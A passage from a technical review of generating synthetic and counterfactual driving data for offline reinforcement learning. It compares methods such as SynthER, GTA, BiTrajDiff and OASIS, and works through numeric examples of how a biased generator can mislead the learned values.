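Zhang, Cui and colleagues then gave the models this missing information. They estimated the depth of each recorded pixel, moved the pixels to where the camera would have been on the new path, and used the unchanged world model to fill the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld, but fell back to about 0.4 when the pixels came from half a second too early. The processing roughly doubled the generation time, to between 90 and 108 seconds per case.

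This failure differs from optimistic bias but can have the same effect on training data. Suppose a car pulls out of a junction in one of every 100 approaches that look the same until then. A perfect world model would show an empty junction in 99 of 100 clips. If researchers pick the one dangerous recording and generate a version in which the ego vehicle accelerates, the road will almost always be clear. Acceleration will look safer than the recorded braking, even though the model predicts traffic correctly overall. The error largely averages out if researchers generate clips from all 100 recordings, but the purpose of generating dangerous data is to concentrate on the rare dangerous recordings.

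A layout-controlled generator does not omit the recorded car, because the car remains in the layout. However, the car will keep to its recorded path even if the new action would have made its driver stop. The other road users in the test by Zhang, Cui and colleagues don't react either, because they follow scripts. The test is therefore limited to about a second, after which real drivers would start to react. Both models had also been trained on real video, so the simulator's images may have lowered their scores.

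### Thirteen futures from one decision

Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) built the *BranchDrive* dataset to compare many actions from the same starting point. An expert program drives a route in CARLA, and the simulator then replays the route 12 times. In each replay, just before the point where the expert reacted to a hazard, the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right for 2.5 seconds at one of three strengths, and then the expert takes over again. Including the expert's own choice, each decision has 13 futures.

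The simulator has to restart the route each time, so small differences can arise before the decision. After checking the controls and how closely the replays matched, Khanzada and colleagues kept 606 of 2,467 decision points, with 7,878 futures in total. Most of the exclusions came from runs in which the car did not carry out the intended action exactly.

Khanzada and colleagues trained networks to predict the car's path and six outcomes, such as the smallest gap to another road user. The networks output numbers rather than video, so the results show how hard it is to predict an action's consequences even without generating images. On 87 test decisions, a network given both the recent driving history and the action had an average path error of 2.20 m over the 2.5 seconds. The error was 4.90 m without the history and 4.24 m without the action. Adding images from six cameras raised the error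 to 2.53 m. Time to collision was much harder to predict than the other outcomes, and they left it out of their comparison of actions.

The network also made the 13 actions look too similar. The spread of its predictions was typically 65% of the real spread, so the worst actions looked less bad than they were and the best actions looked less good.

Choosing the action with the best predicted combination of safety distance, progress and comfort still worked fairly well. It raised the average result from 0.536 for the expert's action to 0.570, compared with 0.611 for the best of the 13 actions. But the chosen actions brought the car 3.3 cm closer to other road users on average than the expert's did, which failed a safety condition that Khanzada and colleagues had set in advance. They then tried a safety margin of 7.5 m, large enough to cover nearly all of the network's errors in predicting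 that distance. With this margin, the rule rejected every alternative in all 88 validation decisions and kept the expert's action.

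## Turning generated scenarios into offline training data

A generated scene consists of moving boxes or video frames, and an offline reinforcement learner can't train on either directly. It needs a transition for every time step, made up of the state, action, reward and next state, plus a flag $d$ that is 1 if the episode ends there and 0 if it continues. Most generated scenes lack the action, the reward and the flag. The motion may also be impossible for a real car.

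### Recovering the ego vehicle's action

Some generators output actions directly, such as the model by Phoolari and colleagues, which outputs acceleration and turning rate. If a planner drives the ego vehicle in closed loop, the simulator can store the planner's commands.

For generators that output positions, researchers can run a vehicle model backwards, as Guillen-Perez did for recorded drives. For a car with wheelbase $L$, speed $v$, heading $\psi$ and time step $\Delta t$, the acceleration $a$ and steering angle $\delta$ are approximately

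$$a_t = \frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t}, \qquad \delta_t = \arctan\left(\frac{L\,(\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t)}{v_t\,\Delta t}\right)$$

A car with a 2.8 m wheelbase moving at 15 m/s needs a steering angle of about 0.019 radians to turn at 0.1 radians per second. The same formula can be used to detect some impossible motion. At 0.5 m/s, the same car would need 1.2 radians of steering to turn at 0.5 radians per second, well beyond Guillen-Perez's limit of 0.8.

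Small position errors cause large acceleration errors, because acceleration is calculated from differences between three successive positions, divided by the square of the time step $\Delta t$. If each position has an independent random error of typically 10 cm, the typical acceleration error is $\sqrt{6}\times 0.1/\Delta t^2$. That is about 1 m/s² with half-second steps and about 24 m/s² with steps of a tenth of a second, which is far harder than any road car can brake. Errors in generated paths are probably smoother, since the network predicts neighbouring positions together. Still, it is safer to smooth the path before calculating accelerations, or to search for controls whose simulated path stays close to the generated one.

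Robotics studies often use an inverse dynamics model instead, which is a network trained on recorded transitions to predict the action that led from one state to the next. It suits a robot with many joints, for which there is no known short formula for the action. For a car, the formula is better because the network is reliable only for motion similar to that in the logs, which does not include emergency swerves.

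### The reward and the end of the episode

If the scene contains positions, a program can compute the reward with the same formula that it applies to recorded driving. The formulas must match, or training will steer the policy toward one kind of scene merely because its rewards are calculated to be higher.

Some scoring formulas do not carry over. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, a study of planning with predicted futures, score the risk of a planned path on real data as

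$$r = \frac{4R_{\text{col}} + R_{\text{near}} + R_{\text{traj}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{comf}}}{6.2}$$

The four terms, each between 0 and 1, stand for collision, near miss, distance from the recorded path and discomfort. A collision contributes up to 65% of the maximum risk, and distance from the recorded path up to 16%. A generated scene has no human path to compare with. If the formula uses the path from the original recording instead, it penalises swerving to avoid a generated hazard.

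The end flag enters the learning target directly:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

When $d = 1$, the learner counts no reward after that step. This is correct for a crash but not for a clip that ends only because its eight seconds are up. A generator may let cars pass through each other and drive on, so a program has to check every step for overlapping bounding boxes, set $d = 1$ at the first collision and delete the rest of the scene.

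### A cut-in as a row of transitions

In this invented example, the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s when a car moves into its lane 12 m ahead and continues at 11 m/s. Each step lasts half a second. The reward is the ego vehicle's speed at the end of the step divided by 15, with 1 subtracted if the time to collision is then under 3 seconds and 100 subtracted for a crash. A real state would include many more numbers, such as the other car's position before it changes lane.

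| Time | Speed and gap | Action | Reward | Next speed and gap | End flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 15 m/s, lane clear | 0 m/s² | 1.00 | 15 m/s, 12 m | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 15 m/s, 12 m | 0 m/s² | 0.00 | 15 m/s, 10 m | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 15 m/s, 10 m | −4 m/s² | 0.87 | 13 m/s, 8.5 m | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 13 m/s, 8.5 m | −4 m/s² | 0.73 | 11 m/s, 8 m | 0 |

After two seconds both cars drive at 11 m/s and the danger is over. If the ego vehicle keeps following at that speed and $\gamma$ is 0.95 per tenth of a second, the last row has a value of about 3.2. If a program sets the end flag on that row because the clip has finished, the value drops to 0.73, and braking looks much less useful than it was.

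These four rows contain no crash, so the learner cannot tell from them why braking mattered. A second version of the scene, without braking, can supply that information. In it, the gap shrinks by 2 m per step and closes after 3.5 seconds. Its last row has a speed of 15 m/s, a gap of 2 m, no braking, a reward of −100 and an end flag of 1. With this version included, braking at a gap of 10 m has a value of about 3.4, and not braking has a value of about −36.

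The second version is simple to compute because a driver who has just cut in rarely reacts to the car behind within a few seconds. In a merge or a crossing, the other driver might react, so the generator would have to produce new traffic for each ego action.

### CounterDrive: labels for generated video

Video contains no position data, so each of these steps is harder. Lu, Yao and colleagues carried out most of them to build *CounterDrive*, a dataset of generated incidents that start from real nuScenes and NAVSIM scenes. A vision-language model takes one front-camera frame and generates a sentence describing the nearby objects, then another describing an accident with one of them, such as the ego vehicle rear-ending the SUV ahead. Wan 2.7, a general video generator, turns the frame and the text into a ten-second clip, from which the team keeps two frames per second.

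OpenVO, a program that estimates camera motion from video, then recovers the ego vehicle's position and heading in each frame. The change in position and heading from one frame to the next serves as the action. A policy that outputs acceleration and steering angle would need these changes converted into those controls.

Human annotators check whether the recovered path matches the video, and the team removes clips with severe distortion or unreliable motion. The annotators also mark the first frame of the incident and record whether the ego vehicle or someone else caused it. The final dataset has 7,445 clips for training and 1,511 for testing.

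CounterDrive has no numerical reward because the clips do not give reliable positions for the other road users. Lu, Yao and colleagues use a ranking instead. From the first incident frame onwards, a network that estimates risk must score the generated clip $r^{\text{cf}}$ above the real clip $r^{\text{fac}}$ from the same scene:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 + r^{\text{fac}} - r^{\text{cf}}\right)$$

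If the real clip scores 0.2 and the generated crash 0.9, the loss is 0.3. Another term pulls the two scores together before the incident, so that the generated clip does not count as riskier too early.

Without CounterDrive, the network scored 0.49 to 0.52 at ranking hazardous and safe clips in the held-out generated set, where 0.5 is chance. With it, the scores rose to between 0.93 and 0.96. The network may have learned partly to recognise generated video, because the riskier clip in every training pair was the generated one, although the term for the frames before the incident works against this. Real NAVSIM scenes provide better evidence, but the gain there was small. Adding CounterDrive to the basic system raised the planning score from 89.7 to 90.5 out of 100.

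RISE uses generated clips to train the networks that predict the future and estimate risk. Its planner learns paths only from real recordings, and RISE does not use reinforcement learning. For a reinforcement learner, the incident frame could mark the end of the episode, and the cause label could determine whether the crash penalty applies to the ego vehicle. A ranking alone is not enough, because Q-learning depends on how much worse one outcome is than another.

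### SynthER: one transition at a time

The remaining methods use a diffusion model to generate transitions, or states that a program then labels, without generating a scene first. Researchers developed them mainly on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots and mazes, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Most of the tests use two learners, implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC. TD3+BC adds a behavioural cloning term to a Q-learning method to keep the policy close to the data.

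Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Experience Replay*, introduced SynthER, the simplest of these methods:

1. Write each recorded transition as one list of numbers, $(s, a, r, s', d)$. For walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, that makes 42 numbers.
2. Train a diffusion model on these lists.
3. Generate 5 million new transitions from pure noise, with 128 denoising steps.
4. Train an ordinary offline learner on the generated transitions.

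In the main offline tests, generated data replaced all the recordings. Average scores on the walking and running robots changed little, from 59.0 to 60.0 for TD3+BC and from 62.1 to 63.7 for implicit Q-learning. Similar scores are a reasonable result, since most of these datasets already have a million transitions or more. The result also depended on the quality of the generator. On one dataset, TD3+BC scored 45.9 with the diffusion model's data, but 27.1 and 24.3 with data from two older types of generative model.

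SynthER helped more when data were scarce. On one walker2d dataset, the learner came close to its original performance with only 3% of the recordings. Larger networks also performed better when trained with generated data, with a gain of 11.7% for TD3+BC, but did not improve when trained on the original data.

Lu, Ball and colleagues checked the transitions generated by SynthER by running the true simulator from the same states and actions. The generated transitions were further from the original data than recorded transitions with random noise added, yet they agreed better with the simulator. For recorded driving, a vehicle model could check only the ego vehicle's movement, not how other drivers would have reacted.

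None of SynthER's offline tests involved driving. SynthER generates the reward together with the states, so a driving transition could contain two overlapping cars but have the reward for an ordinary drive. It is safer to discard the generated reward and compute the reward from the cars' positions.

*FaST* (2026), a successor from November, makes this kind of substitution easier. It generates the state first, then the action given the state, then the next state, the reward and the end flag, each with its own model. Its data trained learners as well as SynthER's did and took less than a ninetieth of the time to generate. Because it generates actions separately, FaST can also draw ten actions for the same state and keep the one that scores highest under a value function. Training on data selected this way beat training on the real data in 11 of 12 settings, by 8.9 points on average. These tests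 again used simulated robots and mazes. In driving, the same structure could try several ego actions in the same traffic scene, provided the next-state model correctly predicts what other road users do.

### Data that follow the learner's own policy

SynthER copies the mix of behaviour in the recordings. As training continues, the learner's policy moves away from that mix, and the generated data cover the learner's own choices less and less. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, steer the generator towards the current policy $\pi$. Their model generates whole stretches of states and actions, written $\tau$, from approximately this distribution:

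$$p_\lambda(\tau) \propto p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)^\lambda$$

This is the same guidance formula that produced near collisions, but the cost is now low for actions the learner would choose. Suppose the recorded drivers brake at 1 m/s² on average as they approach a crossing, the learner would brake at 3 m/s² on average, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The generated braking then averages 2 m/s² with $\lambda = 1$ and 2.5 m/s² with $\lambda = 3$. The data term keeps the average from reaching the learner's 3 m/s².

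The algorithm guides each denoising step by its estimate of the finished trajectory, but shifts only the noisy actions. The denoising network then updates the whole trajectory, so the states adapt to the new actions. In the main tests, the learner trained for 250,000 steps on 16,384 generated trajectories of 16 time steps each. The algorithm then generated a new set with the improved policy, for four rounds in total.

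Jackson and colleagues tested robot and maze tasks, but no driving. On the robot tasks, TD3+BC averaged 44.5 when trained on real data, 41.1 on unguided synthetic data and 49.5 on guided synthetic data, an 11.2% gain over real data. Implicit Q-learning gained much less, from 46.9 to 47.9. In the mazes, TD3+BC's score rose from 73.1 to 99.0, but the results varied widely between the four runs.

A one-step dynamics model is the older way to generate data for the learner's own policy. It predicts the next state, the policy picks an action, and the two alternate. The drawback is that errors build up, so researchers usually stop after about five steps. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Dynamics Models for Long-Horizon Rollout in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two approaches in a method called DyDiff:

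1. Start from a recorded state and let the policy act in a one-step model, which gives a first draft of the actions.
2. Have a diffusion model generate all the states together to fit these actions. After each denoising step, the algorithm puts the given actions and the first state back in place.
3. Let the policy choose new actions for the new states, and repeat the second step.
4. Add the trajectories with high rewards to the training data.

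The motivating experiments used part of a dataset for hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and did not include driving. Data that followed the learner's policy helped more than data that followed the recorded behaviour, and longer rollouts helped more than shorter ones.

Diffusion dynamics models may also work better than plain augmentation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a diffusion world model with SynthER-style data on D4RL, and the world model did better on every task with both TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning. The comparison used only three denoising steps for sampling, compared with SynthER's 128, so it may understate what augmentation can do. *MASTARS* (2026) extends generation to several agents at once, which is closer to traffic. Its diffusion model generates the agents' observations, and separately trained models then add the actions and rewards.

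All these methods learn the consequences of actions from the recordings. A generator trained on careful driving would therefore probably have the same optimistic bias as video world models, even when guidance steers it towards the actions of a reckless policy.

### GTA: improving a recorded trajectory

*GTA* (Lee, Yun et al., 2024) generates new trajectories from real ones instead of from pure noise. It trains a diffusion model on stretches of states, actions and rewards, each labelled with its return, the discounted sum of the rewards. To make a new trajectory, it applies only a fraction $\mu$ of the noise steps to a real one, for example half, and then denoises it conditioned on a higher return. A larger $\mu$ erases more of the original. The target return is the original return multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 1.3$, a trajectory with a return of 50 gets a target of 65.

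The denoising combines two predictions from the same network, one that takes the target return $y$ as an input and one that does not:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (w+1)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

The larger $w$ is, the more strongly the sample follows the target.

Averaged over nine robot datasets, TD3+BC scored 76.9 without augmentation, 78.6 with SynthER and 84.6 with GTA. GTA produced similar gains for conservative Q-learning (78.6 to 85.3) and implicit Q-learning (78.5 to 86.1), but a fourth learner, which started with a higher score, gained only 1.4 points. When GTA used one cautious setting for all nine datasets, TD3+BC reached 79.9, so more than half of its gain came from choosing settings to suit each dataset. For a simulated robot hand that learned from 25 human demonstrations per task, GTA raised the average score from 36.4 to 42.7, but none of the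 tasks in these experiments involved driving.

The error against the true simulator was at least five times higher when generating single transitions than when generating trajectories longer than 16 steps. Partial noising also protects rare events. Lee and colleagues note that end-of-episode signals, which mark crashes in driving data, may disappear if noising erases too much of the original.

GTA could be useful for a recorded cut-in, because a small amount of noise would keep the cut-in while the higher target return steers the generator toward a better response. But the generator can also raise the return by changing the other car, for example by leaving it in its own lane, and then the learner sees an easier scene rather than a better response. Returns are also often negative, because many driving rewards consist mostly of penalties. Multiplying a return of −10 by 1.3 gives −13, so GTA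 would aim for worse driving unless the researchers first shift the rewards above zero.

Lee and colleagues warn that GTA does not train separate dynamics and reward models, so they may not expect large gains in tasks where physical errors matter greatly.

### BiTrajDiff: generating the past as well as the future

*BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a recorded state and uses one diffusion model to generate the states that might follow it and another to generate the states that might have led to it. Joining the two sequences at the recorded state gives a path that may connect situations that never occurred in the same recording. An inverse dynamics model then fills in the actions, and a reward model fills in the rewards.

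In principle, backward generation suits hazards. From one recorded near miss, the backward model could generate several ways into it, such as a late lane change or a driver following too closely, and a policy could learn to avoid all of them. Joining a generated past to a generated future is valid only if the state where they meet contains everything that matters. If that state omits the other car's indicator, its driver might signal left in the generated past and then turn right in the generated future.

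BiTrajDiff filters its trajectories in two stages. It first uses an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, to rate how far each generated state lies from the recordings, and keeps the most ordinary trajectories. Of these, it keeps the ones with the highest total reward. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also filters in two stages, removing trajectories that fit the target environment badly or have low predicted returns.

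Both filters would tend to remove rare dangers from a driving dataset, because events such as near collisions are unusual and earn little reward. For driving, it makes more sense to filter on physical limits and on whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash, and to keep low-reward data when the rewards are correct.

BiTrajDiff raised the average score from 77.5 to 85.5 for implicit Q-learning and from 75.1 to 83.5 for TD3+BC. These tests again used nine simulated robot datasets and no driving data. The best competing augmentation methods reached 84.7 and 80.2, so its advantage over them is much smaller than its gain over no augmentation.

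| Method | Datasets | TD3+BC, real data alone and with the method | Implicit Q-learning, likewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthER | 12 robot datasets | 59.0, 60.0 | 62.1, 63.7 |
| Policy-guided diffusion | 9 robot datasets | 44.5, 49.5 | 46.9, 47.9 |
| GTA | 9 robot datasets | 76.9, 84.6 | 78.5, 86.1 |
| BiTrajDiff | 9 robot datasets | 75.1, 83.5 | 77.5, 85.5 |

GTA and BiTrajDiff used the same nine datasets and had about equal gains. The other two averages are lower partly because they include recordings of random behaviour. Repeating a test can change the result by several points. For example, SynthER added 1.7 points to TD3+BC in Lee and colleagues' experiments and 5.1 points in Qing and colleagues' experiments.

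### OASIS: data that meet a safety limit

A single reward mixes progress and safety, and the size of the crash penalty decides the balance. Safe reinforcement learning keeps them apart. Each transition also carries a cost $c$, and the policy should collect as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le \kappa$$

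Offline data make it difficult to learn a policy that earns high rewards without breaking a safety limit. A learner that has to stay close to the recordings will break the limit if most of them earn high rewards by breaking it, and will be overcautious if most of them are. Weighting the good recordings more heavily works only if there are enough of them.

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) generates the missing data with a diffusion model trained on sequences of states, each paired with its total reward and total cost. To generate a new sequence, the algorithm starts from a recorded state and conditions the model on a high reward and a cost within the limit. An inverse dynamics model then infers the actions, two other networks predict the reward and the cost, and an offline safe learner trains on the result.

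Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated balls, cars and drones, using recordings that mostly exceeded the cost limit. The results below compare the same learner with and without the generated data. Costs above 1 exceed the limit.

| Task | Reward and cost, original data | Reward and cost, OASIS data |
|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.79, 3.25 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| Car, run | 0.96, 2.31 | 0.85, 0.02 |
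| Ball, run | 0.51, 1.96 | 0.28, 0.79 |
| Drone, run | 0.76, 5.19 | 0.13, 0.79 |

OASIS was the only one of nine methods to stay within the limit on all six tasks. It gave up little reward on the car tasks, but the drone policy was safe mainly because it achieved very little. In one task, a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the original was enough to train a good policy.

The "car" here is a simple simulated robot that has to circle an area without leaving its boundaries, or run along a track. There are no other drivers, so the tests don't show how the method would perform in traffic. Yao and colleagues also say that it remains hard to learn a policy with no violations from poor recordings. The method still addresses a weakness of adding dangerous scenes, because it lets researchers choose how much cost the training data contain. But it cannot correct a network's cost labels for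 crashes that are missing from the recordings.

### Unseen conditions outside driving

Most of the tests above use the environment that produced the recordings, so they show better learning from limited data rather than generalisation to new environments. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the harder problem, in which the learner has no data from the environments where it will be tested. It analyses when existing offline methods fail at this and proposes pessimistic algorithms that provably generalise, given recordings from several environments. It uses no synthetic data. For driving, the need for several environments suggests that the variety of recordings may matter as much as their number.

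*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation* covers an easier case, in which the reward model trains on recordings from the original environment and some from the changed one.

*Generalizing offline reinforcement learning to unseen dynamics parameters with synthetic data*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, trains a diffusion model on data collected while agents train online under various dynamics parameters. These parameters are numbers that describe how an environment behaves; for a car, road friction would be one. The model takes the parameters as an input and generates transitions for specific settings, which are then used to train offline agents. These agents did better in settings outside the training range and no worse inside it.

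This is direct evidence that synthetic transitions can help under unseen conditions, but those conditions differ from the training conditions in a numerical value given to the generator. A model that has learned braking on dry and damp roads might reasonably extend the pattern to a wetter road, but a mattress falling off a lorry is not a higher or lower value of any such input. The thesis also used data from agents that were still learning and so made many mistakes, whereas driving logs mostly record competent drivers.

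*Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data* (2025) does something similar for policies that act on images. It varies the recorded images with simple changes, then trains a diffusion model on compressed versions of them to generate more data. On simulated robots and Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, this narrowed the gap between performance in training conditions and in unseen ones without changing the learning algorithm. For a driving policy, the closest equivalent of these unseen conditions would be unfamiliar lighting or scenery. Changing the images does not produce vehicles that behave in unfamiliar ways.

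## Learning from real and generated data together

An offline learner can train on generated transitions with the same network and update rule it uses for recorded ones. Its value estimates then depend partly on recorded driving and partly on the diffusion model's output, which can be wrong.

### What a generator can add

A diffusion model trained only on driving logs contains no facts about traffic that the logs lack. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express this limit with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $X$ be how traffic really behaves, $D$ the logs and $Z$ the trained policy. If everything the policy learns about $X$ comes through $D$, then

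$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Putting a generator between $D$ and $Z$ doesn't relax the limit, because the generator computes its samples from $D$ and random noise. Li, Sun and Deng write about language models, but the theorem applies to any data.

Generated data can help a learner with few examples extract more of what the logs contain. If the logs show drivers braking for cut-ins at 10 m and at 14 m, a generator can fill in the distances between, so the value network is less likely to overfit to the two recordings. SynthER works this way as a compact, smoothed copy of its training data, and Lu, Ball and colleagues found that it could compress some datasets by up to 12.9 times. A generator can also combine familiar movements into scenes that nobody recorded, as CounterScene does when it makes a waiting car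 pull out.

Generated data can also give rare cases more weight, but this is safe only if it changes how often a situation occurs without changing how it ends. A learner trained on a hundred times as many cut-ins should still learn the same value for braking in a cut-in, because a Q-value depends only on what follows a given state and action. Guidance towards crashes changes how situations end, which is why the learner in the earlier closest-gap example braked hard for every nearby car.

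Some gains from generated data do not depend on its content. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) improved conservative Q-learning with five minutes of pre-training on data from a simple Markov chain, a random process unrelated to the task. The distribution of those data hardly mattered. A higher score after adding generated traffic is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything about traffic, unless the study also includes a control with meaningless data.

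New facts have to come from outside the logs. If $S$ is an outside signal, the limit becomes

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S\mid D)$$

so the signal helps to the extent that it reveals something the logs don't. A vehicle model and a check for overlapping boxes both qualify. So does pretraining on varied video, and so do the simulated crashes that Yang, Chitta and colleagues added to ReSim. A guidance cost adds much less, since it specifies that near collisions are wanted but not how often they happen or how drivers react to them.

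Li, Sun and Deng also took a model that judges written answers and repeatedly retrained it on its own earlier judgments, without an outside signal. It accepted fewer answers each time until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed. A traffic generator retrained on its own scenes could drift in the same way.

### One wrong crash rate

Suppose a car approaches a junction where another vehicle may pull out. Braking gives a reward of +5. Continuing gives +10 if there is no crash and −100 if there is. The true crash rate after continuing is 20%, so continuing gives $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$ on average, and the car should brake.

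A generator with the optimistic bias described earlier for world models might generate crashes in only 2% of cases. In its scenes, continuing is worth $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 100 = +7.8$. If a share $f$ of the learner's samples for this choice come from the generator, the learned value is $-12 + 19.8f$.

| Generated share of samples for continuing | Crash rate in the mix | Value of continuing | Better choice according to the learner |
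|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −12.0 | Brake |
| 50% | 11% | −2.1 | Brake |
| 80% | 5.6% | +3.8 | Brake |
| 90% | 3.8% | +5.8 | Continue |
| 100% | 2% | +7.8 | Continue |

The learner chooses to continue when $f$ exceeds $17/19.8$, or about 86%. Here $f$ is the share of generated transitions for this state and action, which can be much higher than their share of the whole dataset. For example, a dataset could have 100,000 recorded and 100,000 generated transitions, in which human drivers continued at such junctions 50 times and the generated car did so 400 times. Generated transitions would make up 50% of the dataset but 89% of the transitions that continue at such junctions, so the learner would continue.

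The error also affects earlier decisions. A learner trained only on the generated outcomes values the junction at 7.8 instead of 5, so it will prefer this route to a safer one worth 6. The example also assumes that recorded drivers who continued crashed at the true rate. Real drivers mostly continue when they can see that the way is clear, so the recorded samples may be optimistic too.

### How much generated data to use

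Recorded outcomes are unbiased in this example, but there are few of them. A single outcome of continuing has a standard deviation of 44 points, so an average over ten recordings is typically wrong by about 14. The generator can supply unlimited samples, but its average is always wrong by 19.8. Giving the generated average a weight of one third reduces the typical error to about 11, lower than with either source alone. With 100 recordings, the best weight for the generated average falls to about 5%. If the generator's crash rate were 18% instead of 2%, the best weight with ten recordings would be about 98%.

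Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, prove a general version of this trade-off for supervised learning. They minimise a mixed loss,

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{synthetic}}$$

and show that their bound on the test error is U-shaped in $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ depends on the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated data, and it reaches 1 when the distance is zero. In their analysis of kernel regression, a standard way of fitting curves, the best number of synthetic samples grows more slowly than the number of real ones. Ten times as many recordings call for only about six times as many generated samples. Experiments on small photographs and on brain scans also showed an optimal ratio.

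For driving, a distance between whole datasets is a poor guide. If continuing at such a junction makes up 0.1% of all transitions, lowering its crash rate from 20% to 2% changes the outcome of only 0.018% of all transitions. The datasets look nearly identical, but the policy still makes the wrong choice. A cap on the synthetic share would have to apply to each kind of situation and action, which requires a way to group them. The section on tests in unseen situations covers how well different shares work in driving tests.

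### Why pessimism can stop working

Pessimistic methods were built for missing data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives their common form as

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated value and $\Gamma$ is larger for actions with less support in the data. Let $\Gamma$ be $44/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ samples. With ten recordings of continuing, the pessimistic value is $-12 - 13.9 = -25.9$. Now add 1,000 generated samples. The average rises to 7.6, and the deduction shrinks to 1.4 because the action appears well covered. Continuing is now worth 6.2, more than braking. The generator has both raised the estimate and removed the protection against a wrong estimate.

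Conservative Q-learning has the same weakness, since its loss pushes up the values of all actions in the dataset, whether recorded or generated. One remedy is to count only recorded samples as support. The deduction in the example then stays at 13.9, continuing is worth −6.3, and the car brakes. But this also lowers the value of every correctly generated manoeuvre that the logs lack, and those are the manoeuvres the researchers wanted to add.

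Penalties for model uncertainty try to separate good generated samples from bad ones. Researchers train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026), a study of cooperating automated vehicles in mixed traffic, uses

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \beta\,\chi(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\chi$ the disagreement and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. It also ends a generated sequence as soon as $\chi$ reaches a set limit.

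Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. If five models trained on the same careful driving estimate the crash rate at 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%, their values for continuing have a standard deviation of only 0.7. The penalty would need a $\beta$ above 4 to make the car brake, and that setting would greatly reduce rewards elsewhere. The method also takes a lot of compute for large generators, since training five models of ReSim's size would take 2,800 GPU days.

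In experiments on a simulated legged robot in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a policy trained without an uncertainty penalty collected more reward inside the model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty lowered the reward in the model and brought it closer to the reward in the simulator. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) points out that a penalty increases the error if the model already underestimates the reward. Its method leaves the reward unchanged and draws high-confidence generated samples more often, while sampling the recorded data uniformly.

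Even a perfect model would not remove all overestimation. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with error-free dynamics, and training still broke down. Generated sequences usually start from recorded states and run for a few steps. The value of the last state is used in the learning target for the state before it, but no transition starts from the last state, so nothing corrects its value. The maximum in Q-learning favors states whose values happen to be too high, and the policy learns to reach them. The final frame of an eight-second driving clip has the same problem, and a penalty on model error doesn't address it.

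### Generating backwards from known states

*RTDiff* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate sequences backward in time, like the backward half of BiTrajDiff, but it generates the actions and rewards along with the states. A detector measures how far each generated state lies from the recordings and cuts the sequence where it strays too far. The remaining path leads from unfamiliar states to a familiar one.

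The direction of generation affects whether an overestimated reward can mislead the policy. Suppose a forward sequence runs from a normal lane position into a gap that the logs never covered, and its reward is too high. The policy starts from the normal position, so it will try the gap. A backward sequence with the same inflated reward starts in the gap and leads out of it. No generated transition leads into the gap, so the policy has no reason to go there.

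On a large simulated maze, 2.7% of the transitions from backward generation led from familiar to unfamiliar states, compared with 11.2% for forward generation and 18.2% for forward generation with the detector. In Yang and Wang's tests on six maze and kitchen tasks with implicit Q-learning, backward data raised the score by an average of 9.6 points, and forward data of the same design raised it by 2.7. The best forward setting, which used sequences of only three steps, raised it by 6.0 and beat the backward data on one of the mazes. The method needs many samples for its best results, and none of the tests involved driving.

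For a car, backward generation could supply recoveries, such as steering a sliding car back into its lane. It supplies few crashes, because a crash doesn't lead back to normal driving, so the −100 in the junction example would still be missing. The argument that overestimates are harmless is also weaker in traffic. An agent in a maze enters an unknown area only by choice, but another driver can force a car into one, where the policy would rely on a generated recovery that might not work.

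### Training against the worst case

Instead of estimating how likely each danger is, a robust objective prepares the policy for bad cases directly. Closed-loop adversarial training does this by solving

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi, f)$$

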